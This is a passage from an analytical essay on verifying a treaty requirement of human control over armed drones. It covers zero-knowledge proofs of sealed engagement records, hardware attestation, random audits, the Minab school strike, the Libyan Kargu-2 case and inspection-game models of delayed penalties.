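This would also remove a disadvantage of sealing the times, because the organisation would no longer have to wait until September to check that the order came first. A could supply the proof when inspectors downloaded the glass boxes on 31 March, so any violation the proof could expose would be detected in less than a month.

| Statement about the attack | Could A prove it without opening the record? | What the proof would depend on |
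|---|---|---|
| A registered key signed the order before the launch | Yes | Honest clocks, and operators who keep their keys |
| The drone received that order before firing | Yes | A glass box that stores incoming codes |
| The console displayed live video for at least 30 seconds before the order | Yes | A console that records what its screen really shows |
| The strike fell within an area and time limit set before launch | Yes | Accurate navigation data, even under jamming |
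| No key signed more than 20 orders in an hour | Yes | A record of every attack |
| The video shows a truck | Only that a particular program classified it as a truck | The program's accuracy |
| The sergeant used the key himself | No, though a fingerprint reader could help | The reader and the people guarding it |
| The sergeant understood the scene and was free to refuse | No | Human judgement |

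The limit on orders per hour might be useful. Software that chooses targets could use a sergeant's key to approve 200 attacks an hour. Each signature would be valid, and only the total would look impossible for a human. A could stay under the limit by spreading the orders over many keys, but then it would have to register more operators than it could plausibly have trained.

Proofs about the video would take a lot of computation. Four minutes of video at 4 megabits a second comes to 120 megabytes. Just proving that it matched its SHA-256 hash would take about 50 billion constraints, over 2,000 times as many as Perry's prototype uses. At the prototype's speed, that would take about seven weeks, and the computer would run out of memory long before it finished. Hash functions designed for such proofs could reduce the work considerably, and Perry cites one that needs less than a hundredth as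 many constraints. Even so, A would do better to seal short items such as times, codes and signatures separately, and to prove statements only about those.

At 37 minutes per attack, 1,000 attacks a day would occupy about 26 computers like the one Perry used. An army could afford that, and the computers could be far from the front.

More computing power would not help with the table's last row, because a proof of this kind can only connect data to other data, and no data record what the sergeant understood. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses a related difficulty with an AI system that drafts an assessment of an employee's fitness for work from confidential medical records, which a physician then reviews. The conclusion depends on a source of judgement outside the computation, and the paper cites earlier work showing that such cases are hard to check quickly even when nothing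 is confidential.

A treaty could define selecting a target as a set of actions, such as watching live video for 30 seconds, marking one object and signing an order. A state could then prove compliance without opening the record, but an operator who simply marked whatever the software suggested would also comply. Someone would have to watch some of the videos to detect this. It seems best to require proofs for every attack and have people judge a small random sample of full records.

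### Why neither side trusts the other's chips

Every "yes" in the table depends on a device having recorded the truth. If A's glass box has a hidden function that changes the launch time from 14:06:30 to 14:06:43, A can produce a valid proof about the wrong time.

Computer makers already sell hardware that is supposed to prevent this. In a process called attestation, a chip signs a statement of which software it is running, using a secret key that its owner cannot normally read. On a drone, the chip might also sign a statement each time the drone switched between operator control and autonomous mode, recording changes that a hash of the installed software cannot show.

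Commercial attestation mainly protects customers who rent computers from a cloud company. An army can keep a drone in its own workshop for months and open the chip, probe it with a laser or alter its power supply to make it malfunction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the gap between commercial attestation and the kind that would withstand a state with physical access as substantial, though narrowing. It also discusses a proposed processor in a sealed case that would destroy its secrets, if necessary by blowing fuses, when somebody tried to break in. On a drone, the case would also have to distinguish tampering from crashes, overheating and gunfire.

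Ben Harack (2026), who studies AI governance at Oxford, similarly thinks that existing hardware is probably good enough for commercial secrets, but that relying on it against a determined effort by the United States or China might be "foolhardy", as he writes in *Lawfare*.

If B made the glass boxes instead, A would worry that they transmitted its drones' positions. A modern processor may have billions of transistors, and researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of a few of them, without altering the visible layout. Taking one chip apart also reveals little about the next one off the production line. A glass box only stores hashes and times, so it can use a much simpler, older chip, which is easier to inspect but doesn't remove the problem.

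Researchers who want to verify how states use large AI data centres have run into the same distrust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, each of which could eventually provide substantial evidence by itself. These checks are meant for thousands of AI chips running for months, while a drone may use one small processor for twenty minutes.

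| Layer | In a data centre | For a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Possible in principle, but A's technicians control the chip |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips | Practical on a cable at the ground station, harder on the drone |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices check whether the declared work explains all the activity | Of little use, because the motors dominate the power consumption |
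| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Carry over, since operators and technicians would know |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers may expose a violation | Carry over, if A lets its soldiers speak |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence independently | Carries over, and B is already doing it |

The three layers that depend on people transfer best. Baker and colleagues consider them the easiest to introduce, but are unsure how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The researchers expect that states could get around the technical layers until there is much more research and testing.

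The first tests of the sensors are discouraging even in a data centre. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the power use of Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much secret computing the readings might not rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. A deliberately disguised workload could hide at least 0.41 of that capacity. The figure fell to 0.059 only under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work. A drone would be harder to check, because a small quadcopter might need 300 watts to hover and only 10 watts for its processor, so the effect of a gust of wind on power use could hide that of any software change.

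Network taps look more promising, because newer designs don't need a chip that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) uses passive optical splitters, pieces of glass that divide a beam of light in two. Each side can hash its own copy of the data on its own computer, and random coin flips make it harder for either to plan around the checks. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on repeating calculations, cross-checking the results and physically guarding the equipment. It would replace the repeated calculations with zero-knowledge proofs if those became practical.

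A splitter could also work at A's ground station if a cable carries the sergeant's commands to the antenna. One beam would go to A's recorder and the other to the organisation's, which would send out only hashes that A had checked. Some drones trail an optical fibre to avoid jamming, and a splitter could capture every command sent to the aircraft through it. But the organisation's recorder would receive the sergeant's data before hashing them, so A would have to guard it day and night near the front and destroy it before B's soldiers arrived. Nothing at the ground station would show what the software did after the command reached the drone.

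Harack suggests that states seal their data at the time and later take it to a neutral data centre that both sides guard. Agreed programs would examine the data there and release only the results. A program's memory can be erased afterwards, unlike an inspector's. This could work for the bridge video, because A would need to trust one building rather than thousands of chips in the field. Human examiners could also watch the sampled videos there.

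### What a yes still gives away

Even a perfect proof reveals that the statement is true, and researchers have begun to measure this leak. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) describes a way to prove that a person wrote a text without showing the record of how they wrote it. Each verdict reveals exactly one bit, a yes or a no. According to the paper, any sound scheme that wrongly accepts 5.8 per cent of false claims must leak at least about 0.81 bits, so there is little room to reduce the leak.

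That calculation assumes that human and machine authorship are equally likely. If 99 per cent of A's attacks are lawful, a correct verdict on whether an attack was lawful would itself give B only about 0.08 bits of information on average, because B would already expect a yes.

B could learn more from when the proofs arrive. If A sent one proof per attack, B could count the attacks. If A had to mark an exception whenever jamming interrupted a link, the exceptions would show B where its jammers worked best. A could avoid much of this by sending a single daily proof that every leaf in its tree contained either no attack or a properly signed order. The proof could be the same size every day, but making it would take far more computing than Perry's prototype needed for one entry. The exceptions would have to stay sealed for some months.

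Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but cautions that this doesn't show how a whole treaty would perform against a hostile state. He wants designers to test what leaks when an adversary asks many questions and combines the answers with other data. He also wants them to give the inspected state evidence of what the organisation collected and kept. For drones, the leakage test could use real exercises in which one team receives only the proofs, its own radar tracks and its jamming logs, and tries to work out how many operators the other side has and where they are.

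## How could a state cheat, and what would expose it?

Hashes and zero-knowledge proofs protect only what State A has sealed. They don't help if A flies a drone it never registered, keeps an attack out of the log, seals a false record, or says in September that a shell destroyed the archive. Nobody seems to have done the systematic study of cheating that Altmann called for, so the countermeasures are based on reasoning and on experience from other fields, not on tests with drones.

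### Unregistered drones

A state could build a batch of drones without glass boxes and keep them off the register, or give them to an allied militia. To make this harder, Altmann wants states to accept inspections of their bases, let observers attend manoeuvres, and exchange photographs and dimensions of each type of remotely operated weapon. An armed drone without a registration number would itself be a violation, so an inspector who found one would not need to know how its software worked.

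B could also help to check the register, because it collects A's wrecks. Suppose B hands over 200 wrecks and all of them have registered numbers. If they were a random sample of A's drones, the organisation could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of the drones were unregistered. But the sample would not be random, because A would use its unregistered drones where B could not reach the wreckage, or set them to self-destruct. B could also file the number off a registered drone to incriminate A.

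Small drones are the hardest to track, because a workshop near the front can assemble them from commercial parts and inspectors would have no reason to visit it. The organisation would depend on people reporting what they know. Gubrud and Altmann propose national laws requiring soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. They also want an independent monitoring group like the one that tracks landmines and cluster munitions. Relying on such reports seems most promising against a large programme, as with the whistleblower programmes proposed for data centres.

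### Unlogged attacks

A registered drone could also attack while its glass box was disconnected. Numbering the box's entries and chaining them together, as in Perry's warhead passport, would let inspectors notice a missing entry if entry 213 followed entry 211, for example. It would not expose this attack, because the box would never have created an entry for it.

Counting munitions could reveal some of these attacks. Suppose a unit received 500 missiles and has 120 left, but its drones logged only 350 launches. The unit has to account for the other 30. Some may have burned in a depot or gone down with a drone before launch, since such losses are common in war. A also keeps the stock books, so inspectors would need to count the missiles themselves periodically. Armies dislike such counts, as the British Admiralty did in 1932, because the counts reveal how much they have left. For drones that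 explode on their targets, inspectors would have to count the drones.

Evidence from the target can expose an unlogged attack if somebody finds it, but a state could choose places and times with few witnesses. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of an arms embargo, found smugglers using similar tactics. They stopped unloading ships during the 90 minutes a day when commercial satellites could photograph the ports, or unloaded them at night. They also stacked containers around the edge of the deck to hide the cargo.

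### Records that were false when A sealed them

A might instead log an attack and seal a staged video of it. The second glass box on the drone makes this harder, and the organisation can also compare the video with evidence that A didn't control. Suppose B's traffic camera filmed a blue van crossing the bridge at 14:05. If the sergeant's video shows an empty bridge at that time, the video is false or its clock is wrong. A has to seal the video before it knows what B's cameras recorded, so a forger would have to get the shadows, the smoke and every passing vehicle right. Most forgeries of a busy place would probably fail this test, but a video of a truck alone in a desert would give the organisation little to compare.

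A simpler deception would be to film a real sergeant pressing a button for show while the software fires by itself. Only evidence from inside the drone could expose this. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command. They aim for an evidence trail that is hard to forge.

### Records that go missing

The organisation could treat a refusal to hand over a record as evidence against A. The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest armies lose records. Suppose 1 per cent of A's attacks broke the rule and A withholds the records of all those attacks, while accidents destroy 2 per cent of the records of its lawful attacks. About a third of the missing records would then be of attacks that broke the rule. That would justify investigating each missing record, but not condemning A for any one of them.

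The total number of missing records would not expose A either. If the organisation asked for 300 records, about nine would be missing. An honest army with the same accident rate would lose about six on average, and nine or more about 15 per cent of the time. A treaty could count missing records above an agreed rate as violations, but A would then hide records up to that rate.

The panel in Libya drew conclusions from silence and obstruction combined with other evidence. It found Emirati military flights suspicious partly because the United Arab Emirates had not answered its questions, but also because the aircraft left from military bases, flew a little-used route and disappeared from public flight trackers. In June 2020, Turkish frigates blocked three attempts by a European naval force to inspect a cargo ship, the *Cirkin*. The ship docked in Misrata the next day, and the port closed to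 other commercial traffic while it unloaded. The panel recorded nine of its twelve warning signs for the *Cirkin* and listed the case as a confirmed violation.

Refusing to hand over a record looks more suspicious than refusing to admit inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman consider weak evidence of cheating. A state may have many reasons to keep foreigners out of a base, but it has fewer to withhold a single year-old record that it promised to keep, especially if it can show the record in a closed room.

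### What can a random audit find?

Suppose a share f of the logged attacks broke the rule. A record chosen at random is lawful with probability 1 − f. If the organisation opens n records from a very large log, the chance that all of them are lawful is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of attacks that broke the rule | 100 records opened | 300 records opened | 1,000 records opened |
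|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

If a fraction f of the records involve violations, the organisation has to open about 3 ÷ f records at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Random audits therefore detect routine violations much more reliably than rare ones. If a state used the autonomous mode for only 10 attacks out of 100,000, an audit of 300 records would have a 3 per cent chance of finding any of them. Those 10 might include the opening strikes of an offensive, when speed mattered most.

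The formula also assumes that examiners recognise every violation they see. If they miss a fifth of them, f becomes 0.8f, and the chance of finding a violation with 300 records and a 1 per cent violation rate falls from 95 to 91 per cent. False alarms are a bigger problem. If examiners wrongly judge 5 per cent of lawful attacks to be violations, they would falsely accuse A about 15 times in the same audit, so a second team would have to re-examine every record that failed.

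The organisation can examine fewer records if it knows which attacks are more likely to involve violations. Suppose A uses the autonomous mode only when B is jamming A's radio links, which happens in a tenth of all attacks. If 1 per cent of all attacks involve violations, then 10 per cent of the jammed attacks do, and a random sample of 29 records from the jammed attacks has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one violation. The organisation should still examine some records from the other attacks, or A would learn which attacks are never checked.

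The formula covers only attacks recorded in the log. If A logs 3,000 lawful attacks and leaves out 300 autonomous ones, the organisation can open all 3,000 records without finding a violation, even though A broke the rule in 9 per cent of its attacks.

Financial auditors face the same problem. Besides checking that the goods listed in a company's books exist, they pick goods in the warehouse and check that the books list them. The organisation could likewise start from craters, wrecks and hospital admissions, and check whether each strike appears in A's log. If it found 300 strikes this way and all were in the log, it could be fairly confident that A had logged nearly all the strikes that outsiders could find. It would know much less about strikes in uninhabited areas or behind A's own lines.

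### The operator who approves everything

Even when a record is complete and genuine, the operator may have approved whatever the software proposed. Approval times can reveal the worst cases. An operator who approved a target half a second after it first appeared on his screen can hardly have judged it. But a short time can be innocent if he had already watched the target for an hour before the software marked it, or if a colleague had already identified it, so the record has to start well before the approval. A long time proves little, since the operator may have been doing something else.

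In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* quoted an anonymous Israeli intelligence officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each person that a program called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli army replied that its analysts must examine targets independently. Lavender produced names for strikes and was not itself an autonomous weapon. Twenty seconds seems far too short to check whether a particular man belongs to an armed group, though it might be enough to recognise a tank.

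The organisation could learn more from how often an operator refuses. Suppose tests show that 2 per cent of the software's proposals are wrong. An operator who caught every mistake would reject about 10 proposals in 500, and the chance that none of the 500 was wrong is about one in 24,000. An operator who approved all 500 almost certainly missed mistakes, but may have been trying to catch them. In exercises, A could insert false targets to see how many its operators reject, much as airports project images of weapons onto luggage scans to test their screeners.

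The recorded screen data can show whether the commander could have made a careful judgement. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to hold fire unless they have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment or target recognition. If a truck was six pixels wide on the screen and the only other information was a label reading "military vehicle", the record would show that the commander had relied on the label. Gubrud and Altmann also suggest a "handshaking" step between operator and system before an attack. For example, an operator might have to describe the target in his own words before firing, although a tired operator would soon learn which descriptions the system accepts.

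### Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A Tomahawk flies to a target chosen before launch, so nobody suspects an autonomous weapon, but the case is relevant here because of what happened before the order to strike.

US officials told The Intercept (2026) that the military had mistaken the school for part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base, and had used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

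Planners were using Maven, a system from the company Palantir that combines satellite images and other intelligence and helps draw up target lists. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that Maven cut much of the work on those lists from hours to minutes. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. This average gives an idea of the time pressure, but it doesn't measure how long each approval took, because many people worked in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before.

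The reports differ on what went wrong between the staff and the software. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites officials quoted by Bloomberg, who said that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to check old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true of different people. A sealed record of the screens would help distinguish trusting the software too much from overriding its warnings, because it would show whether a warning appeared, who dismissed it and how quickly.

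How far AI was at fault also remains uncertain. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. In late October, with the Pentagon's inquiry still unpublished, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, describes people deferring to an algorithm at machine speed. The available reporting supports the claim that some staff relied heavily on Maven, but it does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

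If Cooper and Petraeus are right, the strike would probably have satisfied a strict human-control rule, since a person chose the target and ordered the attack before launch. Because people can decide badly, the rule would have more effect if it also specified what that person had to look at. Recent satellite images of Minab showed a playground and a wall separating the school from the base. If commanders had to view such images without the software's label, the record would at least show whether they had.

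### Signs that B could collect without A's help

If A doesn't cooperate, B and outside investigators have to rely on what they can observe, intercept or dig out of the ground. Kallenborn bases his list of such evidence on *Sherlock Drone*, an article he wrote with Marcel Plichta. Each item on the list also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign of an autonomous attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
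| The drone reacts faster than a person could | The operator had already chosen the target and was waiting for it to appear |
| There are more drones than operators could control | The drones follow pre-programmed routes to targets that people chose, or A has more operators than B thinks |
| The wreck has no radio receiver | The receiver burned, or the drone received its orders through an optical fibre |
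| The wreck contains an AI chip | The chip was for navigation or for steering towards a target the pilot had marked |
| The flight log shows no order before the attack | The log is damaged, or the operator chose the target before take-off |
| B intercepts an order to "go autonomous" | The order concerned navigation, or A sent it to mislead B |

Observers can rule out some of these explanations by watching longer. Kallenborn notes that pre-programmed routes can make a mass of drones look autonomous, but that it is harder for such routes to explain drones that react to events. If 200 drones scatter when a gun opens fire and then attack it from different sides, they are probably not following fixed routes. Even then, the drones may have avoided the gun by themselves while people ordered the attacks.

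Wrecked drones are easiest to examine when they are commercial models, because investigators have reference copies of the components and software. They rarely have these for military drones. *Drone Forensics*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, warns that 3D printing and a global supply of parts will lead to more one-off and heavily modified drones. Investigators can often trace who made the parts, but this does not reveal how anyone used the drone. At Minab, fragments let weapons analysts identify an American missile after President Trump had blamed Iran, but the fragments could not have revealed an outdated database entry.

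Several weak signs of autonomy can together provide strong evidence. Suppose 1 per cent of A's attacks are autonomous, and that a very fast reaction occurs in 60 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. An attack with a very fast reaction then has about a 23 per cent chance of being autonomous. Suppose B also detected no radio signal to the drone, which happens in half of autonomous attacks and 5 per cent of others. The chance rises to about 75 per cent. The rates are invented, and the calculation holds only if the signs are independent. If A uses fibre-guided drones for its quickest attacks, both signs have the same innocent cause, and the second adds very little evidence.

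### What the Libyan case established

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target, is probably the best-known suspected case. The UN panel reported that forces supporting the government in Tripoli pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. It wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked convoys and soldiers, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

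This wording leaves open whether any drone attacked autonomously. The word "or" means that ordinary remotely operated aircraft could have carried out any particular attack. A drone programmed to work without a link to an operator may still have had one and followed the operator's orders. The panel gave no date, place or victim for an autonomous attack. Its list of embargo violations called the same drone a "loitering munition", a broader term for weapons that circle before they strike. The list gave 27 May 2020 as the date the panel identified the weapon, two months after the offensive began.

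The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. In an article reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, The Verge reported that Haftar's forces had "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but the panel used those words about Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer quoted in the article, pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

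A Turkish official denied that anyone had used the drone in this way. Its manufacturer, STM, also denied that it had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Yet STM had advertised onboard learning algorithms that could respond to targets such as vehicles and people. A company has reason to exaggerate what its drone can do in a brochure and to play it down after a UN report, so neither of STM's statements is very good evidence.

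Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that investigators found the remains of a Kargu-2 in Libya. The wreck shows that the drone was in the country, but not whether it was operating autonomously. Kallenborn thought the panel's report heavily implied autonomous use, while McDonald thought only that the drone was capable of it. McDonald's reading seems safer. The panel may have had better evidence than it published, but a footnote to its account of the fighting lists mainly confidential military sources, UN mission reports, published analyses and social media.

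Better evidence might not have established a crime. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the lawyer Hitoshi Nasu notes that the panel did not say whether the drones' use was unlawful. He argues that commanders can comply with existing law without a human decision at the moment of attack, for example by limiting such drones to areas without civilians. Under a rule requiring human control, the missing fact, whether a person made that decision, would have decided the case. Records in the drone's memory or the operator's console could have shown this, but neither Libya's government nor Turkey had any duty to keep them.

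### Evidence that B would rather keep secret

B may know that A broke the rule and decide not to say so. Suppose B's codebreakers read a message in which A's commander orders a drone unit to use the autonomous mode. If B publishes the message, A will change its codes, and B will lose a source that warns it of attacks every week. If B accuses A without publishing the message, other states may not believe it. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma.

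Carnegie and Carson, who developed the idea largely from nuclear cases, argue that an international organisation can ease the dilemma if it can receive and protect secret evidence. B would show the message only to a few officials. It would have to trust them not to leak it, and they would have to judge whether the message was genuine, perhaps without learning how B got it. The rest of the world would have to trust their judgement, much as readers of the Libya report have to trust the panel's confidential sources.

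Sealed records could make this easier, because B's evidence would only have to identify the record to open, not prove the violation. The organisation could then use A's own data to decide the case. It could also hide the request among its random ones. If it normally opens 1 per cent of A's records, A would have little reason to suspect a tip when it asks for one that shows a violation.

This would work only if B used it sparingly. If A knew that it had broken the rule three times and the organisation asked for exactly those three records, the odds of that happening by chance would be one in a million, and A would start looking for the leak. B might therefore report one violation and stay silent about the other two.

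The method also fails if A left the attack out of its log. The organisation would then have no record to open, and B's intercepted message might be the only proof that a human did not decide. If B published the message, it would lose its ability to read A's messages, so in the middle of a war it would probably keep the message secret.

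## Does a penalty that comes later still deter?

Suppose the treaty organisation opens State A's record of the bridge strike in September and finds that the software selected the truck. By then, A has had six months to benefit from its autonomous mode, and a verdict cannot undo the deaths of the two people in the truck. But the prospect of a verdict in September can still prevent a violation in March if it leads a state to hold back.

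### Why neither side can follow a fixed plan

Game theorists have studied inspection games since the 1960s, when they began working on arms control. In these games, an inspector who can't check everything faces a party that might gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats them as an extension of statistical testing, such as checking light bulbs for faults, to cases where a state decides whether to cheat knowing that it may be inspected.

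Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, starts with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. Without checks, nobody who cared only about money would pay. If inspectors checked everybody, everybody would pay, and the company could save money by checking fewer people. In the only stable outcome, both sides act partly at random. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €2. The company then checks 5 per cent of passengers, so dodging the fare costs €3 on average, the same as a ticket. One passenger in 30 dodges, so the fines just cover the cost of the checks.

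In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost, although the city's figures roughly matched the model's checking rate. Avenhaus suspects that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could start work. A treaty organisation could have the same problem if A learned to predict which records it would request.

Because a treaty organisation wants compliance rather than fines, it can do better by announcing its policy in advance, provided that states believe it. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. In von Stengel's *Recursive inspection games* (2016), an inspector commits to a random schedule for a limited number of inspections, and the other party complies as long as some remain. If A knew that the organisation had used its last request in October, A would have nothing to fear in November. A public lottery,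 like the one Patton and Podvig propose for missile silos, could pick a fixed share of the records every month. This would bind the organisation to its policy, and the checks would never run out.

Inspection dates also have to be unpredictable. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, consider a factory that saves money by polluting and an authority that can make one surprise inspection before a thorough one at the end of the period. If the authority always came on 1 June, the factory would start polluting on 2 June. The factory has to vary its start date too, or the authority would inspect the day after. When both choose their dates as well as they can and the inspection never errs, the factory pollutes undetected for 37 per cent of the period on average, or 4.4 months in a year. If the inspection misses a fifth of violations and raises a false alarm 5 per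 cent of the time, their formula gives about 5.4 months. A false alarm helps a factory that hasn't started polluting, because it then knows that the only surprise inspection is over.

### How large does a late penalty have to be?

Suppose the timing of the penalty doesn't matter, and a state gains d if its cheating goes undetected and loses b if it is detected. Avenhaus shows that the state then expects to lose by cheating when the chance of detection is above d/(b + d). If the penalty is three times the gain, any chance above 25 per cent is enough to deter cheating.

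To include delay, suppose that a violator gains g a month, that the organisation catches it after T months with probability p, and that the violator then loses L. A gain or loss next month is worth a fraction δ of the same amount now. Continued cheating does not pay if:

pδᵀL > g(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ)

The left-hand side is the expected penalty, discounted because it comes late. The right-hand side adds up the gains from T months of cheating, each discounted in the same way. For a single violation that gains g once, the right-hand side is just g. With δ = 0.99 and p = 0.5, the penalty has to exceed these amounts:

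| Months until the penalty | Cheating continues until then | One violation only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0g | 2.0g |
| 6 | 12.4g | 2.1g |
| 12 | 25.6g | 2.3g |
| 24 | 54.6g | 2.5g |
| 48 | 124g | 3.2g |

If the cheating continues, waiting twelve months instead of one multiplies the penalty needed to deter it by almost 13. The extra months of gains account for a factor of about 11.4, and discounting the penalty for only 1.12. It is therefore more urgent to discover and end a violation than to punish it. If the cheating stopped after one month, a penalty of 2.3g would be enough even if A didn't pay it until the end of the year.

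This holds only for a fairly patient government. If δ is 0.9, a year's delay raises the requirement to 7.1g for one violation and 51g for continued cheating. A government that sees a one in ten chance of losing power each month might well discount the future that steeply.

Avenhaus reaches a similar conclusion for a nuclear or chemical plant where a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation. He doesn't discount later penalties, so a penalty larger than a full year's gain deters without any earlier inspection. Adding one reliable inspection during the year lowers the penalty needed. If the plant's owner can see the inspection happen, the best date is the middle of the year. No violation can then go undetected for more than six months, so a penalty of half a year's gain is enough. If the owner can't tell whether the inspection has taken place, random timing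 reduces the penalty needed to 37 per cent of a year's gain. A resembles the owner who can see the inspection, because it would have to hand over its own engagement records and would notice every request.

With a single penalty L, once A has broken the rule in January, it may expect to face L next January whatever it does in between, so it has no reason to stop. A treaty would do better to attach a separate penalty to each violation. At 2.3g for each month of cheating, the penalties for a full year would total about 27g, close to the 25.6g in the table, but A would also have a reason to stop in any given month.

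The two columns of the table also assume the same chance of being caught, which is unrealistic because random audits nearly always catch habitual cheating but hardly ever catch a single violation. At a 95 per cent chance of detection, deterring a year of cheating takes a penalty of only 13.5g. If A breaks the rule once in 100,000 attacks and the organisation opens 300 records at random, the chance of detection is 0.3 per cent, and deterring that violation would take a penalty of 376g. The table's low figures for a single violation therefore apply only if B complains or some other evidence points to the right record.

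The formula also omits false accusations. If the organisation would convict an innocent state 5 per cent of the time, complying lowers A's risk of conviction by 45 percentage points instead of 50, and the penalty required for twelve months rises from 25.6g to 28.5g. An honest state would then face an expected loss of about 1.3g, more than it could gain from a month of cheating, and might refuse to join. Severe penalties are therefore acceptable only if verdicts are very reliable.

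### Violations that win the war

Assuming a constant gain of g a month is reasonable for an army that uses the autonomous mode because it saves operators, but not for one that uses it for the three days in which it breaks through the front.

Suppose that victory is worth 100 to A's government, and that breaking the rule raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. Cheating is then worth 10. With p at 0.5 and a delay of twelve months, a penalty of about 23 would deter A if other states could always impose it. But suppose they could impose it only one time in ten if A wins, and only half the time if A loses, because its government may have fallen by then. The penalty would then have to be about 87. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to think of a treaty penalty that a government would fear almost as much as it wanted to win.

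A victor may be able to avoid a later penalty in several ways. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that succeeds in arming secretly can demand better terms from then on, and those terms could include an amnesty. A veto could also protect it, because each of the Security Council's five permanent members can block UN sanctions against itself or an ally.

A government that expects to lose has a different reason to ignore the penalty. If its leaders think they will lose power, and perhaps their lives, if defeated, a fine next year does little more to deter them. Their successors, who may have opposed the war, would have to pay it, and other states might not want to collect it from them.

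Penalties are easier to collect if the money is already out of the violator's reach. Western governments froze around $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, during the war in Ukraine. A treaty could require each party to deposit money with a neutral state and forfeit it if later found to have broken the rules. But a violator could ask for its deposit back in the peace talks, and few governments would deposit anything close to the value of winning a war.

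A late penalty therefore looks most useful against routine violations with modest gains, and least useful against a few violations at the decisive moment.

### Can late information help cooperation?

B can also punish A directly by switching its own drones to autonomous mode. Every month, each army would then have to choose whether to obey the rule and hope the other does too, or break it and risk the other doing the same.

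Game theorists call this a repeated game. The folk theorems show that selfish players can keep cooperating if they care enough about the future. Most of this work assumes that players see what happened straight away. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) drops that assumption.

Their simplest case has a maximum delay, say twelve months. The players treat the calendar as thirteen separate games, which they play in rotation, one round a month. What A does in January of one year affects only what B does in February of the next, by which time B is sure to know about it. Each of the thirteen is an ordinary game without delay, except that its rounds are thirteen months apart, so the players have to be more patient.

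Suppose two states each gain 2 a month if both obey the rule and 1 if neither does, and a state that breaks it alone gains 3. If retaliation is immediate and permanent, the threat of it deters cheating when a state values next month at least half as much as this one. If retaliation comes twelve months late, the state has to value next month at about 95 per cent of this one. That is not an extreme requirement for a secure state, but a state in danger may not meet it. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) likewise finds that cooperation survives fixed delays when players are patient enough, but that at some lower levels of patience, delay can rule out outcomes that would otherwise be possible.

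In the results so far, delay weakens deterrence, but patience can make up for it. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) found that delay can even help. It compared three changes: making players more patient, letting them change their actions more often, and reporting information sooner. The three are equivalent if players can see each other's actions perfectly. If the information is unreliable, greater patience still helps, but when players are already patient, letting them change actions more often or reporting information sooner makes cooperation harder.

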